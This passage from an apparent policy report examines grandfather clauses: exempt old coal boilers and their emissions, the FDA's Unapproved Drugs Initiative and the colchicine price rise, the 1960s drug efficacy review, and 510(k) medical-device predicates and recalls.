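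In a hypothetical case, eight old boilers would each run for 5,000 hours and emit 3 units an hour under a rule that covered every boiler. With an exemption for old boilers, ten would stay in service, each running for 6,000 hours and emitting 4 units an hour. Regulated boilers would emit 1 unit an hour and supply the remaining demand.

The old boilers run for 20,000 more hours, half from heavier use and half from later retirement. Each of those hours replaces an hour at a cleaner boiler and adds 2 units of emissions, for a total of 40,000. The old boilers' higher emission rate adds another unit in each of their 60,000 hours, which brings the total to 100,000 extra units. Most of this comes from the lack of controls, and the rest comes from longer lives and heavier use. A study of retirement alone would miss more than half of the effect.

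The working paper estimates that the exemption added about 1.5 million tons of sulfur dioxide emissions in 1998, about a third of what some 500 exempt boilers emitted. By 2017 the extra emissions had fallen to about 0.5 million tons, as other rules tightened and many owners installed scrubbers despite the exemption. These estimates may be too low, because without the exemption coal power would have cost more and other sources would have replaced some of it.

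Estimates of the damage in money are much less certain than the evidence that exempt boilers lasted longer and ran more. The working paper multiplied the extra tons by the estimated harm from one additional ton in each county in 2011, and acknowledged that this tends to overstate the harm when the change in emissions is large. The highest annual figure in the journal version is less than a twentieth of the working paper's estimate for 1998, even though the journal version found larger effects on retirement and operating hours.

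### Other evidence from old plants

Earlier studies had less detailed data. Nelson, Tietenberg and Donihue (1993) compared the age of power plants with the strictness of regulation in each state, measured by the spending of the state's air-quality agency. According to Bialek and colleagues, the study found that plants were older where regulation was stricter, but that emission rates had no clear relationship with age. Maloney and Brady had found the same link between strictness and age in 1988. But agency spending is a rough measure. A state with many old, dirty plants might spend more on regulation because of them, which would produce the same correlation even if the exemption had no effect.

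Coysh and colleagues (2020) compared coal plants across countries and found a similar pattern, with plants retiring later where the gap between the rules for old and new plants is wider. But Levinson (1999) studied commercial printers and paint manufacturers under New Source Review and found no significant effect on the age of their facilities. This is consistent with theory, since an exemption makes no difference if an owner would keep or replace the equipment anyway. Controls are unusually expensive for coal boilers, so the results for them may not hold in every industry.

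The modification trigger may have shortened the lives of some old plants. In *Enforcement of Vintage Differentiated Regulations* (2012), the economists James Bushnell and Catherine Wolfram compared plants that differed in their risk of losing exempt status, before and after the EPA stepped up enforcement in the late 1990s. They found evidence of reduced investment but no discernible effect on the plants' operating costs, fuel efficiency or emissions. Keohane and colleagues (2009), however, found that plants cut their emissions when they were likely to become targets of enforcement.

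These findings complicate the estimates for coal boilers, because Bialek and colleagues assumed that the trigger did not affect owners' behavior, given that the EPA enforced it lightly for most of the period. If some owners put off repairs for fear of losing the exemption, their boilers would have worn out sooner. The estimated effect on survival would then be a net figure, because the trigger would have offset part of the exemption's effect.

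Local air-quality rules put more direct pressure on old plants. The Clean Air Act requires states to plan how areas with dirty air will meet national standards, and those plans can impose limits on plants exempt from the federal rules for new ones. In *Impacts of the Clean Air Act on the Power Sector*, Karen Clay, Akshaya Jha, Joshua Lewis and Edson Severnini studied nearly every fossil-fuel power plant in the United States from 1938 to 1994 and found that the 1970 Act caused large and lasting falls in output and productivity, but only at plants that opened before 1963.

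An earlier Clean Air Act, passed in 1963, gave the federal government little power but signalled that regulation was coming, and utilities chose the designs and locations of later plants with this in mind. This supports Kaplow's argument that firms can prepare for new rules if they expect to bear the cost. Exempt plants were exempt only from the federal standards for new sources. An old boiler in a polluted county could still face considerable costs under other air-quality rules, which is probably one reason the exemption made less difference there.

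### Why a stricter standard need not raise pollution

In the simple theory, a stricter standard for new plants can increase pollution because owners keep old plants longer. The economist Garth Heutel tested this in 2011 with a computer model of how owners decide when to replace a boiler and how much to spend on pollution controls. Heutel fitted the model to data on American boilers and simulated different rules. In the simulations, stricter standards for new boilers reduced investment in them but did not raise emissions.

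Bialek and colleagues report another result from the same model: the exemption in the 1970 standards made old boilers last longer and increased emissions. The apparent conflict with the previous result arises because the two come from different comparisons. The previous result compares a standard for new boilers with a stricter one while old boilers stay exempt, whereas this one compares the exemption with a rule that has none.

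The simple theory often uses a single owner, who either replaces a plant or keeps it. An industry has boilers of many ages and conditions, so a small rise in the cost of new ones changes the decision for only a few owners. Suppose an industry has 100 old boilers that emit 3 units each, and owners replace 20 of them with boilers that emit 1.5. Total emissions are 270 units. If a stricter standard cuts the rate for new boilers to 1 and owners replace only 18, emissions fall to 264, because the gain from 18 cleaner boilers outweighs the loss from two fewer replacements. In this example, emissions would rise only if the stricter standard deterred more than a quarter of the 20 replacements.

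Delaying the replacement of old plants raises pollution only if new plants would be cleaner even without controls. New plants without controls emit barely less sulfur dioxide than old ones, because the amount depends mainly on the coal and the controls. Delay does more damage for carbon dioxide or car exhaust, because newer designs can be much cleaner or more efficient even without added controls.

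Heutel's result depends on how well the model describes owners' decisions, since nobody has observed the same industry under both standards. It does show that the perverse effect in the theory is possible but depends on the sizes of the effects involved, and that evidence of reduced investment alone does not establish it.

### Cars and free carbon permits

Cars provide a more direct measure of how long people keep old equipment when replacing it becomes more expensive. In *Vehicle Scrappage and Gasoline Policy*, Mark Jacobsen and Arthur van Benthem (2015) used changes in petrol prices, which alter the value of efficient used cars relative to inefficient ones, and tracked how many cars of each type disappeared from American registration records. When a used car's value rises by 10%, its owner becomes about 7% less likely to scrap it in a given year.

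Jacobsen and van Benthem put this figure into a model of fuel-economy standards, which apply only to new cars. The standards make new cars more expensive, which raises the price of used ones and keeps them on the road longer. They estimated that this cancels 13% to 16% of the fuel savings that the standards would otherwise bring, leaving most of the benefit in place. Car owners, unlike utilities, cannot keep rebuilding old equipment for decades at a reasonable price.

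Free emission permits can also keep old plants open, but only if the owner has to keep operating the plant to receive them. In the American sulfur dioxide market that Congress created in 1990, the government based free permits on how much fuel a plant had burned between 1985 and 1987. Owners kept receiving the permits after closing a plant, so Bialek and colleagues conclude that the permits probably had no effect on when boilers retired.

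In the early years of the European Union's carbon market, which began in 2005, most governments stopped giving a plant free permits once it closed, and set some permits aside for new plants. Losing these valuable permits on closure encouraged owners to keep old plants going. The reserve for new plants reduced the disadvantage to entrants, but it also subsidised the construction of plants that emit carbon. Since 2013 most power companies have had to buy their permits, while many factories still receive them free. Free permits can therefore give an incumbent a reason to stay open even where everybody faces the same emissions price.

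### Could Congress have bound the old plants?

In *The Tragic Flaw of the Clean Air Act* (The Regulatory Review, 2016), Revesz, who co-wrote the boiler study, and the lawyer Jack Lienke argue that the exemption was a serious mistake with "grave and lasting consequences for public health". They trace the exemption to political compromises, which they and others discuss in *Grandfathering Coal* (2016). Revesz and Lienke see later attempts to limit pollution from old coal plants, including the Obama administration's Clean Power Plan, as overdue repairs to the law, not a "war on coal".

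The strength of this criticism depends on what else Congress could have passed. If the bill needed the exemption to pass, the realistic alternative in 1970 was a weaker law or none, and new plants would have escaped the federal limits as well. The boiler study can't settle this, because it compares the exemption with the same strict rule for every plant and assumes Congress could have passed that rule.

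Legislators' expectations in the 1970s give the critics some support. If Baker was right that old plants would soon close, an end date twenty or thirty years away would have cost the industry little and should not have been hard to accept. Utilities might have resisted even that, since they were better placed than Congress to know how long a plant could last. But the record suggests that at least some legislators saw the exemption as a short delay and misjudged how owners would respond to it.

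In 1990 Congress brought old plants under a national limit on sulfur dioxide. The permit market covered the largest boilers first and later nearly all boilers above 25 megawatts, including those exempt from New Source Review. Free permits reduced the cost to existing owners without giving them a reason to keep their boilers running. This shows that a legislature can pay incumbents for their support in a less harmful way than exempting them. It is weaker evidence that Congress could have done so in 1970, when it had no experience with such a market and the federal government had only just begun to regulate air pollution on this scale.

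The dispute is also about whether the EPA could have enforced a strict limit in 1970. The limit would have applied to hundreds of plants at once, many of them in places where closure would have threatened the electricity supply. Utilities would have sued, and the EPA might have granted so many extensions that the rule achieved little. The agency's record gives some reason to doubt its enforcement, since more than twenty years passed between the 1977 amendments and the main wave of action against owners who had rebuilt their plants without a permit.

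But the exemption caused part of that delay. To prove a violation, the EPA had to show that work a utility called routine was a modification and that it would increase emissions. With a limit on every plant, it would only have had to measure emissions at the chimney. A universal rule would probably have caused more conflict at first and less in later decades. The strongest criticism of the 1970 law is therefore that its exemption had no end date, not that it failed to make every old plant comply immediately.

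### New plants and new firms

All of this evidence is about how long plants stay open and how much they run, so it shows very little about whether the exemption kept new companies out. The exemption belongs to the plant, not its owner, so a newcomer can get it by buying an exempt plant, while an established utility that builds a new plant does not get it. Construction of new plants could therefore fall without changing the number of competing companies.

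The American electricity industry is also a poor place to study how emission standards affect the entry of new firms. When Congress wrote these rules, most customers bought power from a regional monopoly that owned both the plants and the wires, so few outsiders could have entered whatever the standards were. Many regions later opened their markets to competition, mostly from the 1990s on, and Bialek and colleagues had to assume that this change affected exempt and regulated boilers equally.

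Their study records when boilers retired and how much they ran, and assumes that regulated boilers supplied the remaining electricity, so it does not directly measure the construction of new plants either. To find out whether the exemption made the market more concentrated, a researcher would need to know who owned each plant and who planned to build. It would be useful to test whether independent companies built fewer plants in regions with more exempt capacity after those regions had opened to competition.

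New Source Review gives incumbents one clear advantage over new firms. In counties with dirty air, whoever builds a plant usually has to offset its emissions by obtaining reductions elsewhere. In 2001 the right to emit one ton of sulfur dioxide a year in such areas cost between $6,000 and $7,667. An incumbent that adds a unit at an existing plant may avoid the review altogether by closing an old unit on the same site, as at Cumberland, an option that a newcomer building on an empty site doesn't have.

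## Pharmaceuticals: before-and-after studies of exemption and its removal

For decades the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) let companies sell old drugs that it had never approved. After 2006 it began ordering them off the market, one group at a time, so researchers could follow the same drug before and after its exemption ended. The exemption for old coal boilers never ended, so researchers could only compare exempt boilers with regulated ones.

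### Which old drugs escaped review

In 1937 more than 100 Americans died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, which its manufacturer had made by dissolving a widely used early antibiotic in a poisonous liquid. Congress responded with the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which required companies to satisfy the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it. The Act exempted drugs that were on the market before 25 June 1938.

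In 1962 Congress also required proof that a new drug works, and added a second grandfather clause that exempted qualifying drugs from that requirement only. *Termination of the Food and Drug Administration's Unapproved Drugs Initiative* (2021), a notice from the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, lists the conditions. Before the amendments, the drug must have been on sale in the United States, must not have counted as a new drug under the 1938 Act, and must not have had an application in effect at the FDA. According to Pharmacy Today, its composition and labelling must also have stayed the same since. A drug that the FDA had cleared as safe in 1950 didn't qualify, because it had an application.

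The FDA reads both clauses narrowly. It takes "drug" to mean the whole product, including the inactive ingredients and the way a patient takes it, and the Supreme Court accepted this reading in 1983. The elixir shows why inactive ingredients matter, since its solvent killed people even though its active ingredient was a normal medicine. In the FDA's view, a product loses its exemption if it differs in any respect from its pre-1938 version. According to the FDA's current web page, *Unapproved Drugs*, the agency knows of no human prescription drug lawfully on sale under a grandfather clause.

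Yet in 2006 the FDA estimated that there were as many as several thousand unapproved drug products, according to *Pharmacists unaware they dispense unapproved drugs* (2006). The agency estimated that they made up less than 2% of prescribed drugs, according to Drug Topics. Some contained ingredients from before 1938, and others were copies of drugs that the FDA had cleared between 1938 and 1962. The agency generally permitted such copies (FDA Law Blog, 2007). In one survey, 91% of retail pharmacists believed that the FDA had approved every prescription drug they could dispense.

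Most of these drugs therefore stayed on the market because the FDA did not act against them. For power plants, Congress wrote a loose modification trigger, and owners rebuilt their boilers without losing their exemption. The trigger for drugs is about as strict as possible, but the FDA seldom enforced it for decades, and old drugs lasted as long as old power plants did.

### How the Unapproved Drugs Initiative worked

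In June 2006 the FDA began its Unapproved Drugs Initiative by publishing *Marketed Unapproved Drugs*, a guide to its enforcement plans. The agency would act first against unapproved drugs that posed serious risks. For other unapproved drugs, it wanted companies to apply for approval and offered an incentive to the first that did.

Suppose five companies sell versions of an old heart drug without FDA approval. One of them gathers evidence that its version is safe and effective, perhaps by running a trial, and the FDA approves it. The FDA then tells the other four to stop selling theirs, and each can return to the market only with its own approval. The FDA took 45 such actions between 2006 and 2021. It acted by public notice, by warning letter or, in 17 cases, by an informal request such as a conference call.

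Exclusivity can keep competitors out for years, during which the FDA may not approve a competing drug that relies on the first company's data. *Raising the Barriers to Access to Medicines in the Developing World* lists the U.S. exclusivity periods: three years for data supporting a change to an existing product (such as a new use), five for a new chemical entity, and seven for a drug that treats a rare disease. An ingredient counts as new if the FDA has never approved it, even if doctors have prescribed it for a century.

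The first company to win approval gets a head start even without any such right, because its rivals need time to apply. The 2011 version of the guide said that this company "will have a period of de facto market exclusivity" (quoted by the law firm Morgan Lewis, 2020).

The FDA also wanted to avoid leaving patients without treatment. It says an unapproved drug for a serious condition stays on the market until there is a sufficient and reliable supply of an approved one. This precaution is sensible, but it means that the approval of one company's product usually prompts the removal of everyone else's.

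The 2011 guide added a cut-off date of 19 September 2011. The FDA could act at once against any unapproved drug introduced after that date, but would still deal with older ones in turn. The agency had in effect created a grandfather clause for products that the law did not exempt. Morgan Lewis reports complaints that the date protected existing monopolies.

### Colchicine

Doctors have prescribed colchicine for gout for more than two centuries, and until 2009 Americans bought it as cheap unapproved tablets. *High Versus Low Dosing of Oral Colchicine for Early Acute Gout Flare* (Terkeltaub and colleagues, 2010) reports a trial that URL Pharma ran with fewer than 200 patients. A low dose relieved attacks about as well as the traditional high dose and caused far less diarrhoea. The finding was useful because colchicine is poisonous in large amounts.

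The FDA approved the company's version, Colcrys, in 2009. Colcrys had three years of exclusivity for gout and seven for familial Mediterranean fever, a rare inherited disease that colchicine also treats, so accounts of its exclusivity differ. Healio's *Colchicine prices remain high despite introduction of generics* (2020) gives the three-year term, and KFF Health News' *FDA Seeks a New Way to Review Old Drugs* gives the seven-year term. In the autumn of 2010 the FDA ordered the unapproved tablets off the market.

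Colchicine cost about a dime a pill beforehand and about $4.50 afterwards, according to KFF Health News. In a study reported by Healio, Natalie McCormick and colleagues found that Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, paid 24 cents a pill in 2008, $4.20 in 2011 and $4.66 in 2015, after adjusting for inflation and rebates. Medicaid spent $32.2 million on colchicine in 2017. The same pills would have cost $2.1 million at the old price.

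Colcrys's three years of exclusivity for gout ended in 2012, but the price did not fall. The drug also had patents running until 2029. The first competitors, in 2015, were authorised generics, which are unbranded copies sold with the brand owner's permission, and they cost only slightly less. By late 2020 the FDA had approved more than six independent generics, but McCormick and colleagues found none of them on sale. Once independent competitors arrived, the price fell below $2 a pill. A patient in Omaha who spoke to KFF Health News still faced a bill of $225 for 120 pills, or $1.88 each.

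Little except the FDA's policy could plausibly explain the first jump. The drug was old, its price had been steady for years, and generic colchicine outside the United States still cost about 30 cents a pill in 2020. A before-and-after comparison works well when the change is this large and sudden.

### What happened to gout patients

The effects on health are harder to establish. Ly, Giuriato and Song (2023), in *Changes in Prescription Drug and Health Care Use Over 9 Years*, analysed the insurance claims of Americans with gout from 2007 to 2019. Most had insurance through an employer, and the rest were retirees with supplementary cover. Between 2009 and 2011, the average price of a colchicine prescription rose from $11.25 to $190.49, and the patient's share rose from $7.37 to $39.49.

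| Per patient per year | 2009 | 2011 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colchicine pills | 35.0 | 27.3 | 22.6 |
| Allopurinol pills (to prevent attacks) | 106.8 | 114.4 | 153.4 |
| Steroid pills (another treatment for attacks) | 18.0 | 19.4 | 21.9 |
| Emergency visits for gout | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.17 |

Ly and colleagues then compared the years up to 2010 with the years after, adjusting for age, sex, general health, type of insurance and region. Colchicine use was 27% lower in the later period, and emergency visits for gout were 40% higher. They interpret this to mean that expensive treatment led patients and doctors to put more effort into prevention, but that gout was less well controlled overall.

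The study had no control group of similar patients whose drug stayed cheap. It partly made up for this by checking three other drugs that act on the immune system, whose use did not change in 2011. The fall in colchicine use in the first year therefore looks like a real response to the higher price.

The nine-year figure is less reliable. The study's estimates imply that colchicine use was already falling by about one pill per patient a year before 2010. If that decline had continued, use would have reached about 24 pills by 2019, not far above the actual 22.6. When average use in the earlier years is compared with average use in the later years, much of this older decline is attributed to the price.

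Emergency visits raise a similar doubt. The price of colchicine had already jumped by 2011, but visits kept rising until 2015, when they reached 0.20 per patient. Patients may have gone without the drug only gradually, as old prescriptions ran out. But something unrelated to the price may also have increased visits, and Ly and colleagues name the trend before 2010 as a concern. It is plausible that the higher price led to more emergency visits, but the study supports this only moderately.

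### Prices and shortages across the initiative

Ravi Gupta and colleagues studied the whole initiative from 2006 to 2015, which helps show whether colchicine was an exception. *Study Finds FDA Action on Unapproved Drugs Led to Higher Prices* (Mezher 2017) summarises their results. The FDA had targeted 34 classes of drugs and went on to approve at least one product in 19 of them. Only two of those approvals rested on new clinical trials. The others relied on published literature, on tests comparing the product with an existing one, or on both.

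Gupta and colleagues compared the two years before the FDA acted or a company voluntarily obtained approval with the two years after. Shortages occurred in 17 of the 34 classes (50%) in the first period and 25 (73.5%) in the second. The median shortage lengthened from 31 days to 217. Among the 26 classes with price data, the lowest wholesale price rose by 37% in the typical class.

Other researchers found larger increases, mainly because they looked at the approved products themselves rather than the cheapest product in the class. *Estimating the Impact of Food and Drug Administration's Unapproved Drug Initiative* (Sharma, Schumock and Saffore, 2020) used sales data. Simon Gunter and colleagues followed prices for five years after approval, according to Healio's *FDA's Unapproved Drug Initiative decreased market competition* (2021).

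| Study | Prices covered | Median change |
|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | Lowest price in each of 26 classes | 37% |
| Gupta and colleagues | 10 products that won approval | 122% |
| Sharma and colleagues | 11 products that won approval voluntarily | 245% |
| Gunter and colleagues | 8 drugs that patients take themselves | 157% |

Price changes varied enormously around the medians. In Sharma and colleagues' data, one price fell by 37% and another rose by 9,618%. The samples are also small, so adding or dropping a few drugs could move the medians a long way.

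Gunter and colleagues also counted manufacturers, which makes their study the most direct evidence on market concentration. Five years after approval, the median number of manufacturers per drug had fallen from 5.5 to 3, and six of the eight drugs had fewer manufacturers than before approval. All 21 drugs that the FDA approved under the initiative up to June 2020 had a median exclusivity period of 3.42 years.

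None of these designs shows what would have happened if the FDA had done nothing. If prices of the targeted drugs rise by 37% while prices of similar drugs that the FDA leaves alone rise by 15%, the initiative accounts for only 22 percentage points of the increase. Estimates of the effect on shortages are especially vulnerable to this problem, because shortages became much more common across the American drug supply around 2010 and 2011, in the middle of the period that Gupta and colleagues studied. The FDA also picked some of its targets for poor manufacturing, and a badly run factory is likely to cause a shortage sooner or later whatever the regulator does.

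The case for a real effect on prices is stronger. Several studies using different data found that prices rose, the number of manufacturers also fell, and the biggest increases came after an approval left only one company in the market. KFF Health News gives the example of vasopressin, a blood-pressure drug first developed in 1928. Its price rose by 1,644% after Par Pharmaceutical won approval in 2014, according to the hospital purchasing firm Vizient.

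### The FDA's reply

The FDA told Citeline that Gupta and colleagues had not considered the initiative's broad impact (*Drug Price Hikes, Shortages Follow FDA Crackdown On Unapproved Drugs*). In the 2021 notice, HHS and the FDA added that the prices were not adjusted for inflation. That is true, but inflation of 2% a year adds up to about 8% over four years, so most of the 37% increase would remain.

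The better part of the reply is about safety. Between 1983 and 2006 the FDA learned of 21 deaths of children under two associated with carbinoxamine, an allergy drug that companies promoted for young children although nobody had studied it in them. Unapproved quinine, a malaria drug, was associated with 93 reported deaths between 1969 and 2006, and its labels did not describe all the serious risks. Such a report does not prove that the drug caused the death. But the agency could hardly have written a proper warning for a product it had never reviewed, and the approved versions of both drugs now carry one. The FDA had some safety reason for removing the products in all 45 actions.

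The agency also argues that approved drugs should run short less often because their makers have invested in reliable production. Gupta and colleagues measured only the first two years. Drugs could run short while factories change over and still be in steadier supply later, but the agency offers no figures showing that this happened.

The FDA concedes that a sole approved supplier may charge more, but says it has no power over prices. Some companies did improve the product. Exela Pharma Sciences removed potentially harmful metals from L-cysteine, an ingredient of intravenous feeds for premature babies. Exela's version costs $8.24 per millilitre, against $0.24 for the older one. KFF Health News quoted a purchasing group that normally criticises such increases but praised this work, contrasting it with "slapping a different label" on the same recipe.

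### The end of the initiative and what followed

HHS announced the end of the initiative in November 2020, in the last weeks of the first Trump administration. In its *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding the Department of Health and Human Services' Announcement*, HHS blamed the initiative for "artificial monopolies" and relied heavily on Gupta and colleagues, though it wrongly described all 34 classes as approved drugs. HHS also argued that the FDA had read the exemptions Congress enacted in 1938 and 1962 so narrowly that it had largely eliminated them. Drug manufacturers, including makers of generics, opposed the decision because they wanted to keep the route to approval and exclusivity.

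The Biden administration withdrew the announcement in May 2021 and said in its notice that it had found no evidence that HHS had told the FDA beforehand. It also defended the narrow reading of the exemptions and noted that HHS had blamed the initiative for the 2015 price rise of Daraprim, even though the FDA had approved that drug in 1953.

The return was only partial. The FDA resumed acting against the riskiest products first and promised a new guide to replace the one that HHS had withdrawn, but its web page still lists the old guide as withdrawn and does not link to a new one. In 2021, KFF Health News put the number of unapproved drugs still on sale at 1,500 or more.

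The largest current dispute is over thyroid medicine made from dried pig glands. According to the FDA, about 1.5 million Americans received prescriptions for it in 2024. The agency has never approved the medicine and worries that doses vary from tablet to tablet. In August 2025 it told manufacturers that it would give patients time to switch to approved drugs before it acted. In March 2026 it promised draft guidance by August and said it was prioritizing the riskiest products. APC's *FDA punts on ADT … for now* concluded that the expected deadline of 6 August for phasing out the medicine no longer applied.

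The Alliance for Pharmacy Compounding (APC) represents pharmacists who mix medicines to order. It has an interest in the outcome, because the FDA's position would stop its members from making these drugs. APC (2025) traces that position to a petition from AbbVie, the maker of the best-known brand, Armour Thyroid. AbbVie asked the FDA to bar rival manufacturers unless they had begun a formal programme of trials, as AbbVie had. If only AbbVie then won a licence, the result could resemble what happened with colchicine. The theory of exempt status predicts this kind of lobbying, except that here the incumbent wants the exemption to end, provided that it ends for competitors first.

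### Why removing an exemption created monopolies

Removing the exemption for these drugs often reduced competition, because the companies that lost their place in the market were competitors of the one that stayed. One might expect the opposite, since an exemption normally protects incumbents from entrants.

Colcrys gained a monopoly because the FDA removed the unapproved tablets once the first company qualified, while the law still kept the others from qualifying. Colcrys came onto the market in 2009 at $5 a pill, while unapproved tablets cost less than 50 cents. As long as patients could buy those, the exclusive right to sell an approved version was worth little. Removing the unapproved tablets would not have created a monopoly either if their makers could have won approval quickly. Patents and lawsuits then made the monopoly last longer.

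If the FDA had given all five makers of the hypothetical heart drug a common deadline of four years to win approval, and granted none of them exclusivity against the rest, every maker that met the standard in time could have stayed in the market. Carbinoxamine came closer to this, with two approved products available when the FDA acted against the unapproved ones in 2006 and six by 2021.

If one company runs a trial and its four competitors may use the results, each company has a reason to wait for another to pay for one. Exclusivity solves that problem, but the reward was poorly matched to the evidence produced. The URL Pharma trial was small, and Medicaid's extra spending on colchicine in 2017 alone was about $30 million. Most of the approvals that Gupta and colleagues examined involved no new trial. Vizient has suggested that hospitals and the FDA collect data on old drugs themselves,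 which would give manufacturers less of an excuse to raise prices.

### New drugs after 1962

The best-known study of how drug regulation affects innovation is Sam Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). American companies introduced about 40 new chemical entities a year from 1951 to 1962, but about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman used the growth of the drug market to predict how many would have appeared without the 1962 amendments, got a figure close to the old average, and attributed the whole shortfall to the law. Since the share of ineffective drugs seemed to have changed little, Peltzman concluded that consumers had lost on balance, and that the loss was equivalent to a tax of 5% to 10% on their medicines.

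This too is a before-and-after study, so its results may partly reflect other changes. The number of new drugs had started to fall before 1962. The easier discoveries of the 1940s and 1950s may have been running out, and thalidomide, the sedative that caused severe birth defects around 1960, made companies more cautious in countries with very different laws. Peltzman did not account for these factors in his prediction. The finding on ineffective drugs is also doubtful, because the FDA's review of older medicines found many whose claims lacked proof.

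*Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978), by Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas, compared the United States with Britain, where regulation was lighter. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. If American research productivity would otherwise have fallen as much as Britain's, American regulation cut it by a further half. That is a large effect, but other causes would account for more than half of the decline.

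Thomas later found, in *Regulation and Firm Size* (1990), that FDA regulation severely reduced the research productivity of small firms and did much less damage to large ones. The large firms also sold more because they had fewer competitors, which made up for some or all of their own loss.

These studies measure the effects of the approval rule far more than those of the exemption. The 1962 requirement applied to every new drug, so a large company that had sold aspirin since before 1938 got no easier terms for its next product. The advantage Thomas found for large companies therefore came from a rule that treated all applicants alike. They could spread the cost of trials over more sales and already had staff who knew how to deal with the agency, much as Eyal-Cohen argues about regulation in general. Repealing both grandfather clauses would not have helped the small firms in Thomas's data.

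## Safety records of exempted drugs, devices and tobacco products

The 1962 grandfather clause did not cover most of the thousands of drugs the FDA had cleared since 1938 on evidence of safety alone. The FDA had to find out which of these uncovered drugs worked, and its findings show what a broader exemption would have left on sale.

### What the drug panels found

In 1966 the FDA's commissioner, James Goddard, asked for outside help. The National Academy of Sciences' *The Drug Efficacy Study* describes how 180 specialists formed thirty panels to review 3,000 to 4,000 drugs, with each panel covering a field such as allergy or surgery. Two of the panels reviewed about 300 heart and circulation products, according to the editorial *Cardiovascular Drugs*. The panels read a brief from the manufacturer, further evidence they requested from it, the FDA's files, and the medical literature their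 members knew of, but they ran no trials.

The panels judged each claim separately, so a drug that its maker recommended for both asthma and hay fever received two ratings. The ratings ran from "effective" through "probably effective" and "possibly effective" to "ineffective". Panels could also rate a drug "effective, but" if they had some reservation about it. In 1971 the Academy was still trying to clarify what that rating meant.

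By 1984, the FDA had found 2,225 of 3,443 products effective and 1,051 not effective, with 167 cases still pending, according to Knowledge (XXG), a copy of a Wikipedia article. It had thus found roughly a third of the drugs it ruled on not effective, some of which had been on the market for up to four decades.

"Not effective" often meant that nobody had produced good evidence that a drug worked, so some of the drugs that failed may have worked. The Academy's final report in 1969 called the quality of the evidence poor. The totals also count obscure and best-selling products equally, so a third of products need not mean a third of prescriptions.

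The study did not cover drugs from before 1938, so the same fraction can't be assumed to apply to them. Those drugs had never passed even a safety review, but they included aspirin and others that doctors had good reason to keep using.

Removal was slow. The panels finished in 1969, but the programme ran until the early 1980s, according to *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency*. In one early case, the panels judged Panalba, a combination of antibiotics and one of Upjohn's most popular products, to be both ineffective and hazardous. The FDA's next commissioner, Herbert Ley, predicted that removing it would lead to a long legal fight, and Mintz (1969) reports that Upjohn sued. The company lost on appeal in 1970, but manufacturers of profitable drugs still had a strong incentive to contest each withdrawal.

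In effect, these drugs had a transition period with no fixed end. The FDA still dealt with them much faster than with the unapproved drugs it left alone until 2006. One likely reason is that the panels had reviewed every drug in the group, so the agency had a verdict to act on. *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency* points to the panels as a model for today, because an agency that has approved a product may be reluctant to reverse itself. Carpenter's theory of agency reputation supports this suggestion.

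### How a new device inherits an old exemption

Until 1976 the FDA generally did not review medical devices before they went on sale. The Medical Device Amendments of that year sorted devices into three classes by risk. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), the riskiest devices, Class III, were originally meant to go through full premarket approval. Devices already on the market could stay on sale in the meantime.

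On its own, such an exemption would have put newcomers at a severe disadvantage. An incumbent could have kept selling its surgical clamp while an entrant with a nearly identical clamp waited for a review. The law avoided this by letting a company sell a new device if it could show "substantial equivalence" to a predicate, which could be a device from before 1976 or one that had lawfully come onto the market since. This route is called 510(k), after a section of the law. The Institute of Medicine notes that Congress meant it as a "short-term expedient" while the FDA classified the devices already on sale.

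A device that enters by this route can itself become a predicate, so exempt status can pass from one device to the next. Suppose the FDA accepts a new mesh as equivalent if it is no more than 10% stiffer than its predicate. After ten such steps, the latest mesh could be about 2.6 times as stiff as the original, although each step was small. The actual test involves judgment instead of a fixed percentage, but small differences can add up in the same way. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, a case study of a surgical robot, calls this "predicate creep" and lists metal-on-metal hip implants and surgical meshes among the failures researchers have linked to it. Regulators licensing AI models would similarly have to decide how to treat altered versions of approved models.

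Surgical meshes, which support weak tissue in operations such as hernia repair, are an especially well-documented case. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* traced the predicates of meshes back through the FDA's records. Mersilene, a mesh sold before the 1976 cut-off, had 183 descendants, all of which came later.

Eleven meshes in the network had more than 100 descendants each. Two of them, including Mersilene, predated the law, and the FDA's website held no information on their safety or effectiveness. For six others, the legally required summary was missing. The summaries for the last three mentioned laboratory tests without giving results and contained no clinical data. A surgeon could therefore have traced a mesh back to its earliest ancestor without learning why regulators considered it safe. This doesn't prove that nobody tested the meshes on patients, because the FDA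 may have seen evidence that it never published.

The FDA asked the Institute of Medicine, which advised the government on health, whether clearing devices for their equivalence to earlier ones, called predicates, protected patients and promoted innovation as well as it could. Medical Xpress' *FDA should invest in developing a new medical device clearance process* (2011) reports that the institute's committee found that this route had no legal basis for screening moderate-risk devices for safety and effectiveness, and that no reform could give it one. A finding of equivalence establishes only that a device is about as safe as its predicate. If nobody has evaluated the predicate, the finding is little evidence that either device is safe. The committee recommended a new system that would combine review before sale with better monitoring afterwards.

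Companies also kept using the 510(k) route for high-risk (Class III) devices long after 1976. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform*, a review of earlier research, cites figures from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Between 2003 and 2007, companies submitted 342 Class III devices through 510(k), and the FDA cleared 228 of them. The GAO concluded that the FDA should either move such devices to a lower class or require full approval for them.

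Defenders of the route can point to its speed. In the same five years, companies made 13,199 submissions through 510(k) for devices in the two lower classes and 217 original applications for full approval. Without the route, the FDA would have faced about sixty times as many full reviews if companies had still applied. Many of those reviews would have been of slightly different versions of familiar products, for which a new trial would teach doctors very little.

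The route also helps small manufacturers. Thomas's study of drugs found that full review hurt small firms most. 510(k) is unusual among grandfather clauses because it extends much of the incumbents' privilege to entrants. The drawback is that the exemption grows with each new device, whereas the exemptions for power plants and old drugs cover a fixed group.

### What recalls reveal about the route

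Recalls are the most common measure of the safety of devices cleared in this way. Diana Zuckerman and colleagues examined the 113 most serious recalls from 2005 to 2009, which involved a reasonable chance of grave harm or death. Of the 113 devices, 80 (71%) had been cleared through 510(k) and another eight had been exempt from review, according to the summary in *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform*.

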